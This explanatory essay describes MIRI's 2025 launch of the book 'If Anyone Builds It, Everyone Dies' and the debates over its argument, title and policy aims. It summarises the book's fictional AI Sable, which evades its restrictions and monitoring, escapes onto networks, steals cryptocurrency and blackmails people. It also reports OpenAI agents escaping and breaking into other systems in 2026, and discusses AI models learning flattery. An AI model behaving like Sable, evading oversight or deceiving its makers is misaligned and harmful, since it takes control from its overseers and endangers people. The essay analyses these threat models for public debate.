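# How MIRI launched "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" in 2025

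## The book, the people behind it and what the launch was for

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a short book for general readers by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It came out in the United States on 16 September 2025 and in Britain two days later. It is about superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at nearly every mental task. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if anyone builds such a system with methods like today's, it will kill everyone on Earth.

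MIRI ran a four-month campaign for the book, in which its staff asked supporters to preorder, collected endorsements, tried for a place on the bestseller lists and lined up interviews. In its July 2025 newsletter, MIRI described *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as its "major attempt to warn the policy world and the general public about AI". It wanted sales because it thought they would help bring about an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

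### The authors and their thesis

Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI in 2000 and is one of the founding researchers of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Soares worked at Microsoft and Google before he joined the institute in 2014, and became its executive director a year later, according to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*. He is now its president. Both had written a great deal for technical readers, but neither had written a mass-market book before.

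Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) insist on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that they mean the title literally. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) explains their reasoning. Engineers train a modern AI system rather than writing it line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can tell from those numbers how it will behave. A system trained to succeed comes to pursue goals, in the sense that a chess engine "wants" to win, and training gives its makers little control over which goals those are. A superintelligence with strange goals would have little use for humans and would win any conflict with them. Yudkowsky and Soares give no firm date for this. They propose a treaty under which governments would monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down research that could lead to superintelligence.

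Kraus considers the case vivid but unproven, because nobody knows how hard alignment is, whether a hostile system would succeed, or what will happen before one exists. MIRI was promoting a conclusion that informed readers dispute and a policy far more drastic than anything governments were considering.

### From research to public warning

Yudkowsky and his co-founders, Brian and Sabine Atkins, started MIRI to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky gave up that assumption, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. It spent some years building a community of people concerned about the risks of AI, then moved in 2013 to the mathematical theory of intelligent agents and in 2017 to a research programme with much more engineering. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the 2017 programme had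 "largely failed". This history comes from MIRI (2024), a strategy update by Malo Bourgon, who had just become chief executive.

MIRI then spent two years regrouping. On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published a post, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, announcing "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy and calling survival unattainable.

The public reaction to AI in 2023 gave the institute a reason to try something else. ChatGPT had made the subject familiar. In March Yudkowsky wrote an opinion piece for TIME that called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. Stewart, who edits MIRI's newsletter, reported that the piece was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and prompted questions at a White House press briefing. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and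 nuclear war. Late in the year Bourgon attended a Senate forum, which Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking attendees how likely they thought doomsday was.

These are signs of attention rather than agreement, and Bourgon did not oversell them. The update describes policy work as "very unlikely to save us" and every other plan as even less likely to. MIRI therefore put policy and communications ahead of research from the start of 2024, with communications in a supporting role.

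Lisa Thiergart, who managed the research programme, disagreed in a note to the same update, arguing that research remained MIRI's comparative advantage over the longer term. Thiergart wanted technical and preferably empirical arguments aimed at government science advisers, regulators and decision-makers in the AI companies, and rated these above public communication built on philosophical argument. A book for general readers is close to the kind of work Thiergart ranked lower. The disagreement remains unresolved because MIRI never ran the two approaches side by side.

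In MIRI's May 2024 communications strategy, Gretta Duleba, then the communications manager, listed projects under consideration, including a "short, powerful book for general audiences" and a detailed online reference for material the book would have to leave out. She divided content into "rock", which stays useful for years, and "wave", which follows the news. In her model, someone hears about the danger on a talk show, looks it up, finds a website or a book, and then follows MIRI on social media, where they see the subject repeatedly. Interviews would be wasted if curious listeners had nothing solid to turn to afterwards, so Duleba wanted to begin with the rock content.

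Soares gives a more personal account in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, an essay MIRI published in the summer of 2025. He writes that he learned from private meetings with elected officials in Washington that the message was working, and that he came back and told Yudkowsky the time was ripe. As an example, he describes a dinner with an elected official, without saying where it took place. He urged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest of them suggested only that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that superintelligence could wipe out humanity and that the process might start in as little as three years.

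The dinner is a good anecdote but thin evidence. Soares says that he cannot share the details of such dinners, and that some people have told him the officials are only repeating what their supporters want to hear. He also dates his collection of these stories to "the last year or so", when work on the book had probably already begun, so the dinner explains why he stayed confident better than why he started.

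### How the launch was supposed to work

In *Yudkowsky and Soares Announce Major New Book*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI gave two immediate reasons why humanity was racing towards disaster. Too few people know of the danger, and some who do are afraid of looking silly if they speak about it. He argued that if public figures simply began to talk, nobody would feel the need to discuss the subject in hushed tones any more.

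A private briefing can inform people who don't know about an issue, but it does little for a senator who is already worried and assumes that colleagues would laugh, because that senator lacks evidence about what other people think. A bestseller with respected names on its cover helps provide that evidence, since everyone can see that everyone else has seen it. This is the best argument for MIRI putting so much effort into a visible success when it could have mailed the same text to a few thousand influential readers.

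Put together from the statements of Bensinger, Soares and Duleba, the chain runs like this:

1. Early orders and purchases in the week of publication put the book on a bestseller list.
2. The ranking brings more readers and more press attention, and interviews carry the argument to many people who will never open the book.
3. The book's success and its endorsements show that serious people take the danger seriously, which makes it less embarrassing to say so.
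4. Public figures who were privately worried begin to speak. Voters hear them, and officials find that they can raise the subject safely.
5. Governments negotiate a halt.

Steps 3 and 4 describe a change in the Overton window, the range of opinions that people can voice in public without seeming extreme. Duleba wrote that MIRI wanted to "shatter" the window, while others hoped to shift it. Because legislators work by compromise, she expected them to weaken any strong measure unless they had understood for themselves that the alternative was death, including their own children's. She named policymakers and their staff as the main audience, but thought that aiming at them alone would be expensive and probably insufficient. Some of them lack the background to judge the argument and turn to advisers, so MIRI also wanted to reach advisers, especially those with experience in national security.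 It wanted to reach the general public too, because elected officials want to please their constituents.

A publisher and a publicity team can work directly on steps 1 and 2 by asking for orders, buying advertising and booking interviews. They can also secure the endorsements in step 3, but they can't control whether an endorsement makes anyone else braver. Steps 4 and 5 depend on politicians, AI companies and foreign governments, which all have their own reasons to do nothing.

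The gap between steps 3 and 4 was visible before the book came out. Bourgon, who had given advance copies to many people, reported in MIRI's *New Endorsements for "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) that many members of Congress, executive branch officials and their staffs had declined to comment publicly, often after praising the book in private. Soares wrote that none of the members of Congress who had praised it privately would endorse it yet. Their silence fits Bensinger's diagnosis that people feared looking silly, but it would look much the same if they had praised the book out of politeness. MIRI could not tell which explanation was right from private conversations, and only officials speaking up later would settle it.

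In *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, a page of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an increasing number already do, and quote public statements from several. A hesitant politician may find it more useful to see that others have already spoken out than to read another argument.

Yudkowsky told The Bookseller, in *The Bodley Head signs urgent AI call to action*, that the book would succeed if an international treaty stopped the further escalation of AI capabilities. If everyone is dead, he said, it will have failed however many copies it sold, though he added that sales "probably help".

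### The timetable and the team

In its publication-day post, *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" release day!*, MIRI described 18 months of preparation, most of it behind the scenes, which puts the start around March 2024. Soares, who posts on the forum LessWrong as So8res, announced the book there in *Eliezer and I wrote a book* (2025).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About March 2024 | Preparation began |
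| May 2024 | MIRI's communications strategy mentioned a short book for general readers |
| Mid-May 2025 | MIRI announced the book and opened preorders; Soares posted on LessWrong on 14 May |
| 30 May 2025 | Last date for endorsements to appear in or on the printed book |
| 18 June 2025 | Bourgon published endorsements from scientists and former security officials |
| 16 September 2025 | Little, Brown and Company published the US edition |
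| 18 September 2025 | The Bodley Head published the UK edition |

Little, Brown and Company, part of the Hachette group, published the American edition. The literary agent Max Brockman sold the British and Commonwealth rights to The Bodley Head. The publicist DEY worked on the press campaign, and Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, built the book's website.

MIRI's own staff did much of the rest. Howe wrote in *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* that the communications team had two members at the start of 2024 and hired three more by the end of April. Howe also mentioned at least one large project that the team was not ready to discuss, which was very likely the book. By the end of 2025, MIRI had roughly seven full-time communications employees, including both of the book's authors (MIRI, 2025).

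The launch relied heavily on Yudkowsky and Soares. In 2024 Duleba had written that MIRI was already short of Yudkowsky's time, energy and endurance, and that it hoped to find another spokesperson and make him less central. A book with his name on it worked against that aim, though Soares, as co-author, could at least take some of the interviews.

### Why MIRI did not publish the book itself

A reader on LessWrong asked under Soares's announcement why people had to wait four months for a finished text if the authors believed the threat was imminent. A MIRI employee replied that nobody was holding the book back and that a September release was about as fast as the publishing industry could manage. A more typical schedule, the employee said, would have added another 3 to 20 months. MIRI had considered self-publishing but expected a much smaller audience. The employee called the wait "a real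 cost" but accepted it because the book had to reach people beyond those who would hear of it from a friend on LessWrong.

MIRI could have put a free file online in May and reached its existing readers at once, but most of them already knew the argument. It chose a commercial publisher to get printed copies into shops, a conventional media tour and a better chance at the bestseller lists. The publisher's reputation also gave the authors some credibility, which matters when fear of looking silly holds people back. MIRI made the delay matter less by directing impatient readers to *The Problem*, a free explainer on its website.

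The authors gave up some control as well as time. The American and British publishers chose different covers and subtitles, and the British edition was subtitled *The Case Against Superintelligent AI*. When a LessWrong reader asked why the subtitles differed and called the British one stale, the reply was that many stakeholders are involved in subtitles and cover art, and that authors rarely have the final say over artwork. MIRI's advance estimate of the smaller audience for a self-published book can't be checked against a second launch, but it was reasonable for a campaign that depended on bookshops, reviewers and television producers.

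## Writing for readers with no technical background

A commercial publisher could get the book to people who had never heard of MIRI, but they also had to be able to follow it. Nearly everything Yudkowsky and Soares had written before was for readers who knew the field. In a review for Asterisk, Clara Collier described the new audience as the "sane and happy majority" who have never waded through the internal debates about AI safety. By Scott Alexander's figures in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, 66% of Americans had never used ChatGPT and 20% had never heard of it.

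### From "AGI Ruin" to a 60,000-word book

MIRI already had introductions to its argument. An employee listed several under Soares's announcement on LessWrong, for people who didn't want to wait for the book in September. One was "AGI Ruin", an essay on why alignment looks hard, which the employee called "(semi)technical". It was originally written for readers who already belonged, at least loosely, to the communities around LessWrong and effective altruism, so MIRI edited a version for wider use.

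*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) was written for outsiders, independently of the book. It takes about half an hour to read and makes five key points, the first of which is "There isn't a ceiling at human-level capabilities." In support, it cites the three most cited living AI scientists, Geoffrey Hinton's estimates of extinction risk, and the speed at which a program mastered the board game Go. It abbreviates "artificial superintelligence" to ASI throughout. It reads like a briefing paper, and a policy adviser could check it claim by claim.

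Yudkowsky and Soares address a similar subject with a parable, which Alexander quotes at length. About two million years ago, a group of gods is playing a game in which each sponsors a family of living things. The god of the hominids announces that it has nearly won. The others point out that its apes have no armour, claws or poison, and the redwood-god cannot see how the animal's metabolism could produce rocket fuel. Readers know how the game turned out, so they can see the mistake without first accepting a definition of intelligence or an expert's authority. The parable shows only that intelligence was decisive once, for one kind of animal. It does not address whether machines can be more intelligent than people, which MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 1* lists among the topics of the book's first chapter.

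This style took a lot of rewriting. Soares said the finished book was about 60,000 words and had taken over a year of work. Someone who had helped with it commented under the announcement that Soares and others had been "relentlessly paring and grinding" the text. The same person had read an early draft a year before, so most of that time went into revising it after it could already be read from start to finish.

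The helper said that, besides being clear, the book was meant to make readers feel that their neighbours and political leaders could understand it too. That could ease the fear of looking silly, since people find it easier to bring up an argument when they expect others to follow it.

The early praise came mostly from people who were already close to the subject and could not read the book as a newcomer would. Bensinger, who had spent years making the same arguments, told the authors that they had "SOLVED THE PROBLEM" of how to make them. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who agrees with most of the thesis, wrote in *Book Review* that the book was the "final form" of Yudkowsky-style explanation for new audiences. The helper who praised the redrafting had followed the topic for years and felt that the draft finally connected the steps. Reviewers from outside were divided. Vera Linß, who reviewed the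 book for the German news agency KNA in *Maschine gegen Mensch* (2026), thought that the authors explained their fear quite plausibly, while The Spectator's *The end is nigh* (2025) dismissed the book as "third-rate sci-fi" mixed with poor technical analysis.

### Parables, old disasters and one invented AI

The book has three parts. The first explains why superintelligence would be dangerous, the second tells a story about how it might kill everyone, and the third covers what people should do. Most of the explanation is about one step in the argument, how an AI ends up with goals its makers did not intend. Alexander thought the authors handled this step remarkably well but wondered whether it was the one most people doubt.

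He suspected that the real obstacle was the number of catastrophes people hear predicted, from falling sperm counts to dying bees and collapsing birth rates. They cannot investigate them all, so they shrug and wait for firmer evidence, which usually works. On this view, a persuasive book needs to explain why that response is wrong for AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that history is full of catastrophic risks that people minimised and ignored, with examples from leaded petrol to Chornobyl. These suit a general reader, who has heard of them and needs no technical knowledge to see that experts and companies offered false comfort. In the Guardian, Shariatmadari (2025), *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, objects that history is also full of catastrophes that never came. He mentions Malthus on population and the Y2K bug, and adds that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy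 humanity "no later than 2010". He also points out that a serial doom-monger can still be right. The historical disasters therefore remove one bad reason for dismissing the book, the belief that somebody responsible would have noticed the danger, but they are not evidence either way about AI.

The middle part of the book follows an invented AI called Sable, made by a company called Galvanic. The company's engineers leave Sable to think for sixteen hours overnight. Sable works out how to get past its restrictions, spreads through company networks after its release, and pays for more computer chips by stealing cryptocurrency and blackmailing people with stolen data. The authors say this is only an example and that nobody can know how events would really go. They add that they could have told a story with thousands of superhuman AIs instead of one.

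A single story is much easier to remember than a list of possibilities, but readers may judge the whole argument by whether they believe the story's details. Those details have held up well so far. On the anniversary of publication, MIRI recounted how AI agents at OpenAI got out onto the internet in the spring of 2026 and had broken into other companies' systems by July. Linß, writing two weeks later, found it oppressive how much of the Sable story matched reality.

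### "Grown, not crafted" in two versions

The second chapter, "Grown, Not Crafted", presents the claim that AI systems acquire goals nobody chose. It shows better than any other chapter how a technical argument was adapted for general readers.

The technical version starts with a function. A language model takes in some text and returns a probability for every possible next word. What it returns depends on billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as θ. The loss, L(θ), measures how badly the model is doing. In the first stage of training it is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next in a human text. If the model gave that word a probability of 1, the loss for that word is zero, and it climbs as the probability falls. Gradient descent then changes all the parameters by a small step:

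θ(new) = θ(old) − η∇L(θ(old))

The gradient, ∇L, is a list of how steeply the loss would rise if each parameter went up slightly. Multiplying the gradient by a small number, η, and subtracting the result from the parameters lowers the loss. Computers repeat this step an enormous number of times. In later stages, companies replace the prediction score with other scores, such as whether the model solved a maths problem or how well another AI model rated its answer.

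The loss formula has no term for what the model is trying to do, because it depends only on the model's outputs. Suppose the same training could produce either of two models. Model A tries to do what is good for the user, and model B tries to get the user's approval. If they give the same answer in every situation that comes up in training, they get the same loss. They may still behave completely differently in a situation that training never covered. Good behaviour in training therefore doesn't establish which of many possible goals produced it.

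MIRI's *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page of the online supplement, uses nearly the same pair of goals and adds a reason to expect something like B. Gradient descent strengthens whatever improves the score soonest, and crude impulses are easier to reach than long-term plans. The page compares this to squirrels, which hoard nuts by instinct, without knowing that winter is coming, because natural selection could produce that instinct long before it could produce a brain that understands winter. MIRI suggests that, in the same way, companies rewarded models for pleasing users and got an impulse to flatter, which persisted when the user was at risk of psychosis.

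That page is worded fairly cautiously. MIRI "would guess" that today's AIs are picking up strange impulses, and it calls the squirrel pattern only one way that things might go wrong. The argument so far supports the claim that engineers don't control which goals their AIs end up with. The conclusion that AI would cause extinction also requires that those goals leave no room for people and that the AI be able to act on them.

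*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* leaves out the formula. According to SuperSummary's study guide, the book describes training as repeated changes to the numbers that make the answers "less bad", and compares it with natural selection. Its main illustration is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and it produced a mix of drives for food, sex and status. Their descendants use contraception, join monasteries and found companies, which nobody could have predicted from the original target.

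The book next describes a chatbot called Mink, whose makers train it to keep users chatting. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine what it would do as a superintelligence, depending on how complicated the outcome of its training is. With no complications, Mink keeps people in cages and makes them chat with delight around the clock. With a minor complication, it prefers artificial partners, so it kills everyone and talks to those. With a modest one, meaningless strings such as "SoLiDgOldMaGiKaRp" satisfy it better than conversation, so it has other AIs send it those forever. With a big one, it likes its partners to be angry. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a real system to have many complications at once.

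The plain version keeps the two most important ideas: what a training process selects for can differ from what the resulting mind wants, and the difference may stay hidden until circumstances change. The contraception example explains the second idea better than A(x) and B(x) do. The Mink example also shows why a sensible-looking target offers little protection, since each ending follows from a target that a real company might well choose.

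The version for non-technical readers mostly leaves out what they would need to check the argument. Readers who know that the score depends only on outputs can ask how varied the training situations were, or whether researchers could inspect the model's internals to tell A from B. With only the evolution story, they can ask just whether AI is like evolution, and in some ways it isn't. In *Max Harms's Shortform*, MIRI researcher Max Harms agreed that the analogy is informative but "of limited value", first because evolution wasn't trying to achieve anything. Engineers do have goals, and they can examine what they have grown and change the training.

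The book's vocabulary also causes trouble. One reader complained in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies review, part 2* that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on words like "grown" and "wants", and on their own phrase "goes hard" for an AI that never gives up. They use "want" only in the sense that a chess engine "wants" to win, but readers who miss this will picture a creature with feelings and may reject the argument because of it.

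Collier's deeper objection was that Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion about alien goals in 2006, when he expected programmers to build AI by hand. If handcrafted AI would have been just as dangerous, she asked, why spend a chapter on the fact that modern AI is grown? Max Harms (2025), in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, accepted that the danger doesn't depend on any particular design. But he wrote that discussing current systems shows that the authors know how those systems work, and starts from things readers have heard of, like ChatGPT. It also makes clear how little researchers understand about what goes on inside the systems, and which tools they have for changing it.

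Those are good reasons to teach it this way, but only the last two bear on whether the conclusion is true. "Grown, not crafted" explains why the problem is harder today than it might have been. A reader who remembers only the slogan could easily think that AI would be safe if engineers went back to writing it by hand, which MIRI has never believed.

### The supplement

To keep the book short, MIRI moved a great deal of material to the book's website, where each chapter has answers to common questions and longer discussions of background. MIRI's communications team assembled these pages, "a herculean effort" according to the front page, and its technical governance team helped draft a treaty for the site.

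MIRI's *Resources for Introduction* tells visitors to look up a particular question or objection rather than read the supplement from end to end, and to submit a new one if nobody has answered it. The chapter pages begin by listing what the book already covers. *Resources for Chapter 2*, for instance, refers readers to the book for what gradient descent is and in what sense AIs are grown.

There are good reasons to split the text this way. Alexander wrote that objections to AI risk are practically endless and many are bizarre, so an author who tries to answer them all in advance starts to sound unhinged. An advance reader made a similar point on LessWrong, praising the book for telling one unified story without stopping for too many objections. MIRI could also update the online supplement after the book was printed, adding newer examples to its collection of strange AI behaviour.

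Its answers on human training data show what a reader of the book alone can miss. Collier objected that the most capable AI systems may not have such alien goals, because they learn from text written by people, which is full of human values and ways of thinking. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith similarly argues that a model already has to grasp what people mean by helpfulness and honesty early in training, which plausibly gives it many human-like representations.

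MIRI's supplement uses two analogies to address whether training on human data makes an AI humanlike. *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?* describes an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a bar, to show that predicting many people is different from being one of them. She gets very good at it while staying sober, and being drunk would make her predictions worse. *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier* addresses whether learning from people at least nudges an AI's goals towards human ideas, and begins "Yes, but this doesn’t help much." It compares the effect to asking monkeys at typewriters for one act of *Hamlet* instead of the complete works of Shakespeare, which makes success astronomically more likely but leaves the task hopeless.

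The actress comparison is effective against the idea that a model becomes human-like just by predicting humans. It is less effective against the hope that companies could train a model to act kindly until it really is kind. MIRI mostly responds to that hope by saying that optimists need further arguments, which is fair but leaves the question open. The *Hamlet* comparison assumes that only a tiny range of values would be good enough. If a rough version of human values were acceptable, the improved odds might matter a lot.

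The supplement concedes that human data makes human concepts more likely to figure in an AI's goals, but it disputes how much this matters. Someone deciding whether to believe the book would want to know both points.

Other omissions affect the policy more than the argument, and the missing details would reassure many voters. The authors want it to be illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Without the supplement, that limit sounds like a threat to anyone with a good computer. MIRI explains there that a leading chip in mid-2025 cost about $30,000 and was designed for data centres. It also says that people could keep the AI tools they already have and that it favours exceptions for medical AI, with oversight.

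### Collier's criticism and MIRI's reply

Collier found the book more accessible than the authors' earlier work and "marginally less condescending", but "significantly less coherent". She thought it was full of examples that didn't quite make sense and premises the authors never fully explained. She advised newcomers who wanted the real argument to read Yudkowsky's old blog posts instead.

One of Collier's examples was Sydney, the personality of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which declared its love for a journalist and raged when he would not leave his wife. The book uses Sydney as an example of AI developing in alien ways. Collier thought Sydney behaved like a jealous ex-girlfriend, which is very human. She also found the example unconvincing because the book doesn't mention that companies have since made such behaviour rare. Harms answered that nobody knows whether Sydney had anything like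 human motives, and that newer models have misbehaved in other ways.

Collier's main complaint concerned fast takeoff, the idea that AI will jump from below human ability to far above it. In Yudkowsky's older writing, the jump comes from an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems get better at AI research and so build better AI systems. The book gives the idea two sentences in its introduction. Later, Yudkowsky and Soares write that "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test." Collier argued that having one shot dooms us only if practice on weaker systems teaches us too little about the dangerous one, and that it will teach us plenty if progress is gradual. Their certainty therefore rests on a sudden jump that they hardly defend. Yudkowsky, who had seen an earlier version of her essay, told her that his arguments don't depend on a sudden jump.

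Harms defended him by comparing the problem to a killer asteroid spotted late. Humanity would have one chance to deflect it, and although everything learned from earlier space missions would help, a miss would still kill everyone. Harms argued that AI also allows only one try because failure is irreversible, whether progress is fast or slow. Harms added that the authors deliberately wrote the story so that Sable cannot improve itself much until after it has taken control, to show that the danger doesn't need an intelligence explosion. Harms said they had left parts of their worldview undefended because those parts weren't central to the thesis, which is "what makes the book so short and straightforward", and repeatedly referred readers to the supplement. Another MIRI employee said more bluntly that the book addresses Collier's objection about human text, and that the supplement already did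 too because the staff had expected it.

In the comments under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier admitted that she had described the intelligence explosion too loosely, but she kept her main point. She thought Yudkowsky and Soares had set out to show that current plans will certainly fail, and had shown only that they might. In the book's story, the company's "clever tricks" for controlling AI break once Sable is smart enough, but Collier objected that "this is a parable, not an argument". The safeguards are bound to fail in a story if the writer calls them shallow and the AI's abilities deep.

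A long exchange followed about what happens to Sable that night. Collier thought the story showed an AI waking up with new desires and abilities. Another commenter quoted a passage saying that such thoughts were not unprecedented, and noted that the engineers had built in Sable's non-English reasoning, which Collier had said it developed for itself. A third agreed that Collier was wrong about this but thought a corrected version of her complaint was still valid, because Sable's thinking later changes in a way that defeats the monitoring and makes it more capable. All of them knew the field well and had the text in front of them, and they still disagreed about whether the story depends on a sudden jump, so the book's intended readers have little chance of working it out.

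The supplement works well for objections that readers think of themselves. Someone who wonders whether AI might pick up human values from human text knows what to look for and can find an answer in minutes. It is even more useful to journalists, congressional staff and advisers, who have a professional reason to check and pass on what they find. It helps less when the book leaves out a premise, because readers who don't notice the gap won't search for the page that fills it, and those who do notice may conclude that the authors have no answer. Neither Harms nor Collier offered any evidence of how many people go from the book to the website. MIRI also set itself a stricter standard when it said that the book was meant "to stand on its own and to cover the entire core argument".

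By that standard, the objection about gradual progress needed a clear answer in print, since it is the main reason many safety researchers are more hopeful than MIRI. Harms used the asteroid to answer it in one paragraph, and a 60,000-word book had room for a similar paragraph.

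## Stating extinction outright in the title and the message

Far more people will read a book's title than the book itself, and a title has less room for explanation. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is deliberately blunt, with no "could", "might" or "probably". When Soares announced the book, he wrote that many people who are alarmed about AI worry about sounding alarmist, and that he and Yudkowsky were trying to "break that logjam".

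MIRI had settled on this way of speaking at least a year earlier. In the 2024 communications strategy, Duleba wrote that several people had advised her to be more diplomatic and to build up credibility instead of using it up by being weird. She declined, partly because plenty of organisations already took that approach. Many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public, which left an opening for MIRI to be candid. She also thought audiences could tell when someone was manipulating them. Most importantly, she doubted anything less than the full message would produce strong enough laws. She accepted that, in the short term, some people might discount MIRI or stop inviting it.

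### What the authors mean by "everyone dies"

The title leaves out the book's condition that the builders use something like today's techniques and understanding. In *The title is reasonable*, a defence posted on LessWrong, Raemon (2025) points out that this condition leaves a lot open. Someone can accept the book's thesis and still expect researchers to understand AI far better before anyone builds a superintelligence.

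Readers easily overlook the "if" in the title. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* says the book's authors believe that AI research will inevitably produce superintelligent machines, which will inevitably kill everyone. They can't believe that superintelligence is inevitable, since they wrote the book to persuade governments to stop that research.

"Everyone dies" is a simplification too. *The title is reasonable* quotes a passage from the online supplement in which Yudkowsky and Soares deny that the title expresses complete certainty. They compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might conceivably save the friend. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, still objected in the comments. He expected an AI takeover to kill most people, but put the chance that it would kill literally everyone at perhaps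 30%.

Soares replied that he thought survival less likely than Greenblatt did and counted more outcomes as death. An AI might keep creatures that are to humans what dogs are to wolves, or sell digital copies of people to aliens. He thought mentioning such exceptions would only confuse and frustrate a general audience. That seems right for a book title, since hardly anyone would find the exceptions comforting.

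The authors' confidence also bothered sympathetic readers. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, took them to be claiming a probability above 98%. He thought nobody could defend such a figure on such an uncertain subject, and that many readers would rightly be put off by it. In his view, anything above 20% would be much easier to defend and would justify many of the same actions. He still thought the book would probably do more good than harm. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, complained that the title made it hard to support the book without also endorsing its claim, which is awkward for a campaign that depends on endorsements.

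Soares seems to agree that the policy doesn't need the stronger claim. In a tweet that Raemon copied into the comments, he found it weird that AI developers could put the chance of killing everyone at 25% without adding that the world would be better off if somebody stopped them all. On that view, a title with a 25% chance of extinction could have supported the same treaty. Yudkowsky and Soares chose the stronger claim because they believe it and because they think audiences respond to people who say what they believe.

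### The argument for courage

Soares argued for this in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, the June 2025 MIRI essay that includes the story of his dinner with an elected official. He starts from the idea that listeners take social cues from the speaker, so they treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker treats the threat as obvious and serious.

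He adds that speakers have good reason to be confident, because Nobel laureates, heads of AI companies and the most cited researchers in the field have all said that the problem is real. If a listener dismisses the concern, the speaker can ask what the listener knows that those people don't. One reader replied that an appeal to authority looks suspicious when someone has just asked for an explanation, and that policymakers hear contradictory claims about AI all the time. The authorities also support a weaker claim than the book's. Most of them have said that extinction is a serious risk, which shows that the worry isn't fringe, but few have said that they expect it.

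The essay's most original argument is that mild proposals undermine warnings of extinction. Soares asks why anyone who believed that everybody was about to die would propose a law requiring annual reports. He thinks listeners notice the mismatch and conclude that the speaker is hiding something. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a page of the online supplement, Soares extends this to people who fear superintelligence but talk about job losses or bioterrorism. He says their arguments tend to sound slightly off because they don't think those are the main problems. He adds that rules against deepfakes won't stop a superintelligence, and that there may be no time to lead the public from deepfakes to superintelligence.

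Soares uses "courage" to mean saying what you think the main problem is, not being rude. He acknowledges that apparent arrogance can annoy people and cause a backlash. In a footnote to the LessWrong copy of the MIRI essay, he imagines someone telling a senator what they believe, saying the senator needn't agree, and offering to work together where their interests overlap. In the replies, he gives "I'm not talking about a tiny risk" as an example of a courageous message. He doesn't consider it courageous to warn about terrorists with bioweapons if the speaker's real worry is superintelligence, or to argue that even a very small chance of extinction deserves attention if the speaker thinks the chance is large.

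Content and tone are harder to separate in conversation. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who admitted that he and Soares both get mixed reviews for how they come across, agreed that speakers shouldn't seem ashamed. But he thought it was a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the audience doesn't find it obvious, because people then wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots and feel less free to ask for reasons. Soares answered that he didn't want anyone to condescend or pretend. He wanted people to stop getting lost in arguments over whether the risk is 25% or 90% and to start from the recklessness of building superintelligence with so little idea of how to control it. Even Raemon, who defends the title, complains that Yudkowsky often argues in person as if he were talking to idiots, though Raemon found none of that in the book.

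Soares's main evidence that courage works was the praise the book had already received from people outside the AI field. The LessWrong moderator who picked the essay for wider promotion found this only moderately convincing, because so much depended on how MIRI had collected the quotes, and asked for proper research into which kinds of rhetoric work on which audiences. Soares also tended to read ambiguous signs in his own favour. When Senator Ted Cruz asked Elon Musk on a podcast, "How real is the prospect of killer robots annihilating humanity?", some of Soares's friends took the dismissive tone as a bad sign, but Soares took the question as a good sign because Cruz was at least thinking about the danger. If he counts even a dismissive question as progress, it is hard to say what a politician could do that would be evidence against his theory.

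### SB 1047

The best-documented test of the argument is California's SB 1047. In Soares's summary, the bill would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature weakened it before passing it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

Soares had advised friends among the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to write rules strong enough to prevent it. After the veto, one of them told him that his advice had been dead wrong. The friend thought the bill was just slightly too controversial and that watering it down a little more might have saved it.

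Soares drew the opposite lesson. He cited Cruz, who had said regulation would put the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance, who had said it would entrench the existing technology giants. Soares thought politicians had mistaken a bill about survival for an attempt to regulate a normal young industry for the benefit of its biggest firms, because the bill hardly mentioned what its authors were afraid of.

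Both of them would have predicted a veto. A slightly too controversial bill would narrowly fail if controversy kills bills, and this one should also have failed if bills fail because their authors hide the real reason for them. Soares conceded that the episode "didn't actually discriminate between our views". The remarks by Cruz and Vance don't settle the disagreement either. Both were talking about regulation in general, and a senator who worries about losing to China could raise the same objection to a bill that mentions extinction in its first line.

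The two friends were also judging the bill by different standards. Soares recalled telling the drafters that his version would be less likely to pass but would do more for the public conversation, though he warned that hindsight might have coloured his memory. The drafter could therefore have been right about the vote even if Soares was right about the conversation. One critic asked which opponents a stronger bill would have won over, since the AI companies and investors who had lobbied against the mild one surely wouldn't have changed sides. Soares named nobody and said he had no strong view on whether a bolder bill would have passed. He added that the actual bill had done harm by implying that annual reports could deal with the problem.

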